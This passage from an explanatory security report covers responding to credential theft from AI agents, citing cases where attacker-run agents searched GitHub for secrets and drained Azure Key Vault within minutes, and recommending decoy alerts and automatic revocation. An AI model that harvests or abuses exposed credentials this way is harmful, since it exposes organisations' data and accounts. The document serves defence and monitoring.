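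Last, the owner has to find out what else the agent read. Records of its tool calls and the files it opened can show this, as can the conversation it sent to the model provider. One forgotten credential can lead to many others, as in an intrusion that *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions, which began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. In METR's investigation, its staff and an outside security company found no compromise beyond the one stolen key.

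### How fast the response has to be

The formula in the last section counts data that leaves before the owner stops the agent. A stolen credential can do harm until the owner revokes it, so the speed of revocation also matters. Reports from Microsoft, METR and Google describe stolen credentials and how attackers used them. They give some idea of the speed and scale involved, but don't test how well egress monitoring works.

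Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who use ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets that let them log in as an organisation's applications. In one case Microsoft observed, an attacking agent found such a secret, logged in, and began taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after the search started. According to Help Net Security, some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface. It succeeded with the correct version about 28 seconds later, without human help.

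The five-minute figure comes from a single case and may not be typical. It is measured from the start of the attacker's search, so it doesn't show how long the secret had been public. The case still shows that a thief can use a credential almost as soon as they find it. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that a security team could meet a five-minute target for acknowledging alerts and still lose the data.

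At METR, most of the damage occurred before the theft was detected, so responding faster after that would have saved very little. METR has since started monitoring for unusual use of its keys, shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and worked to remove meaningless alerts. A one-week lifetime might have cut the loss to about a third, but only if the thief couldn't take the replacement key from the same server.

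Google's report describes a server that held over 23,800 secrets. At two minutes each, one person would need about 793 hours to revoke them, or 33 days without a break. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a financially motivated attacker used a group of agents to compromise thousands of third-party credentials. According to CyberInsider, Google has not seen attackers' agents find and exploit unknown software flaws in real targets entirely on their own, but stolen credentials let attackers log in without such a flaw.

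Owners should therefore automate the response to alerts that are rarely false, such as those raised when someone uses a decoy or when a real credential appears in a request that should contain a placeholder. The system can immediately stop the agent and revoke its credentials, then ask a person to investigate. If revocation had to wait 30 minutes for a person's approval, the thief would have six times as long as the agent in Microsoft's case needed. For weaker alerts, the system can pause the agent and let a person decide whether to revoke its credentials.

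Automatic revocation needs testing, because a mistake could leave a stolen credential working or cut off every agent at once. The owner can trigger an alert with a harmless token and measure how long it takes for the code host to reject the token and for the agent to resume work with a new one.
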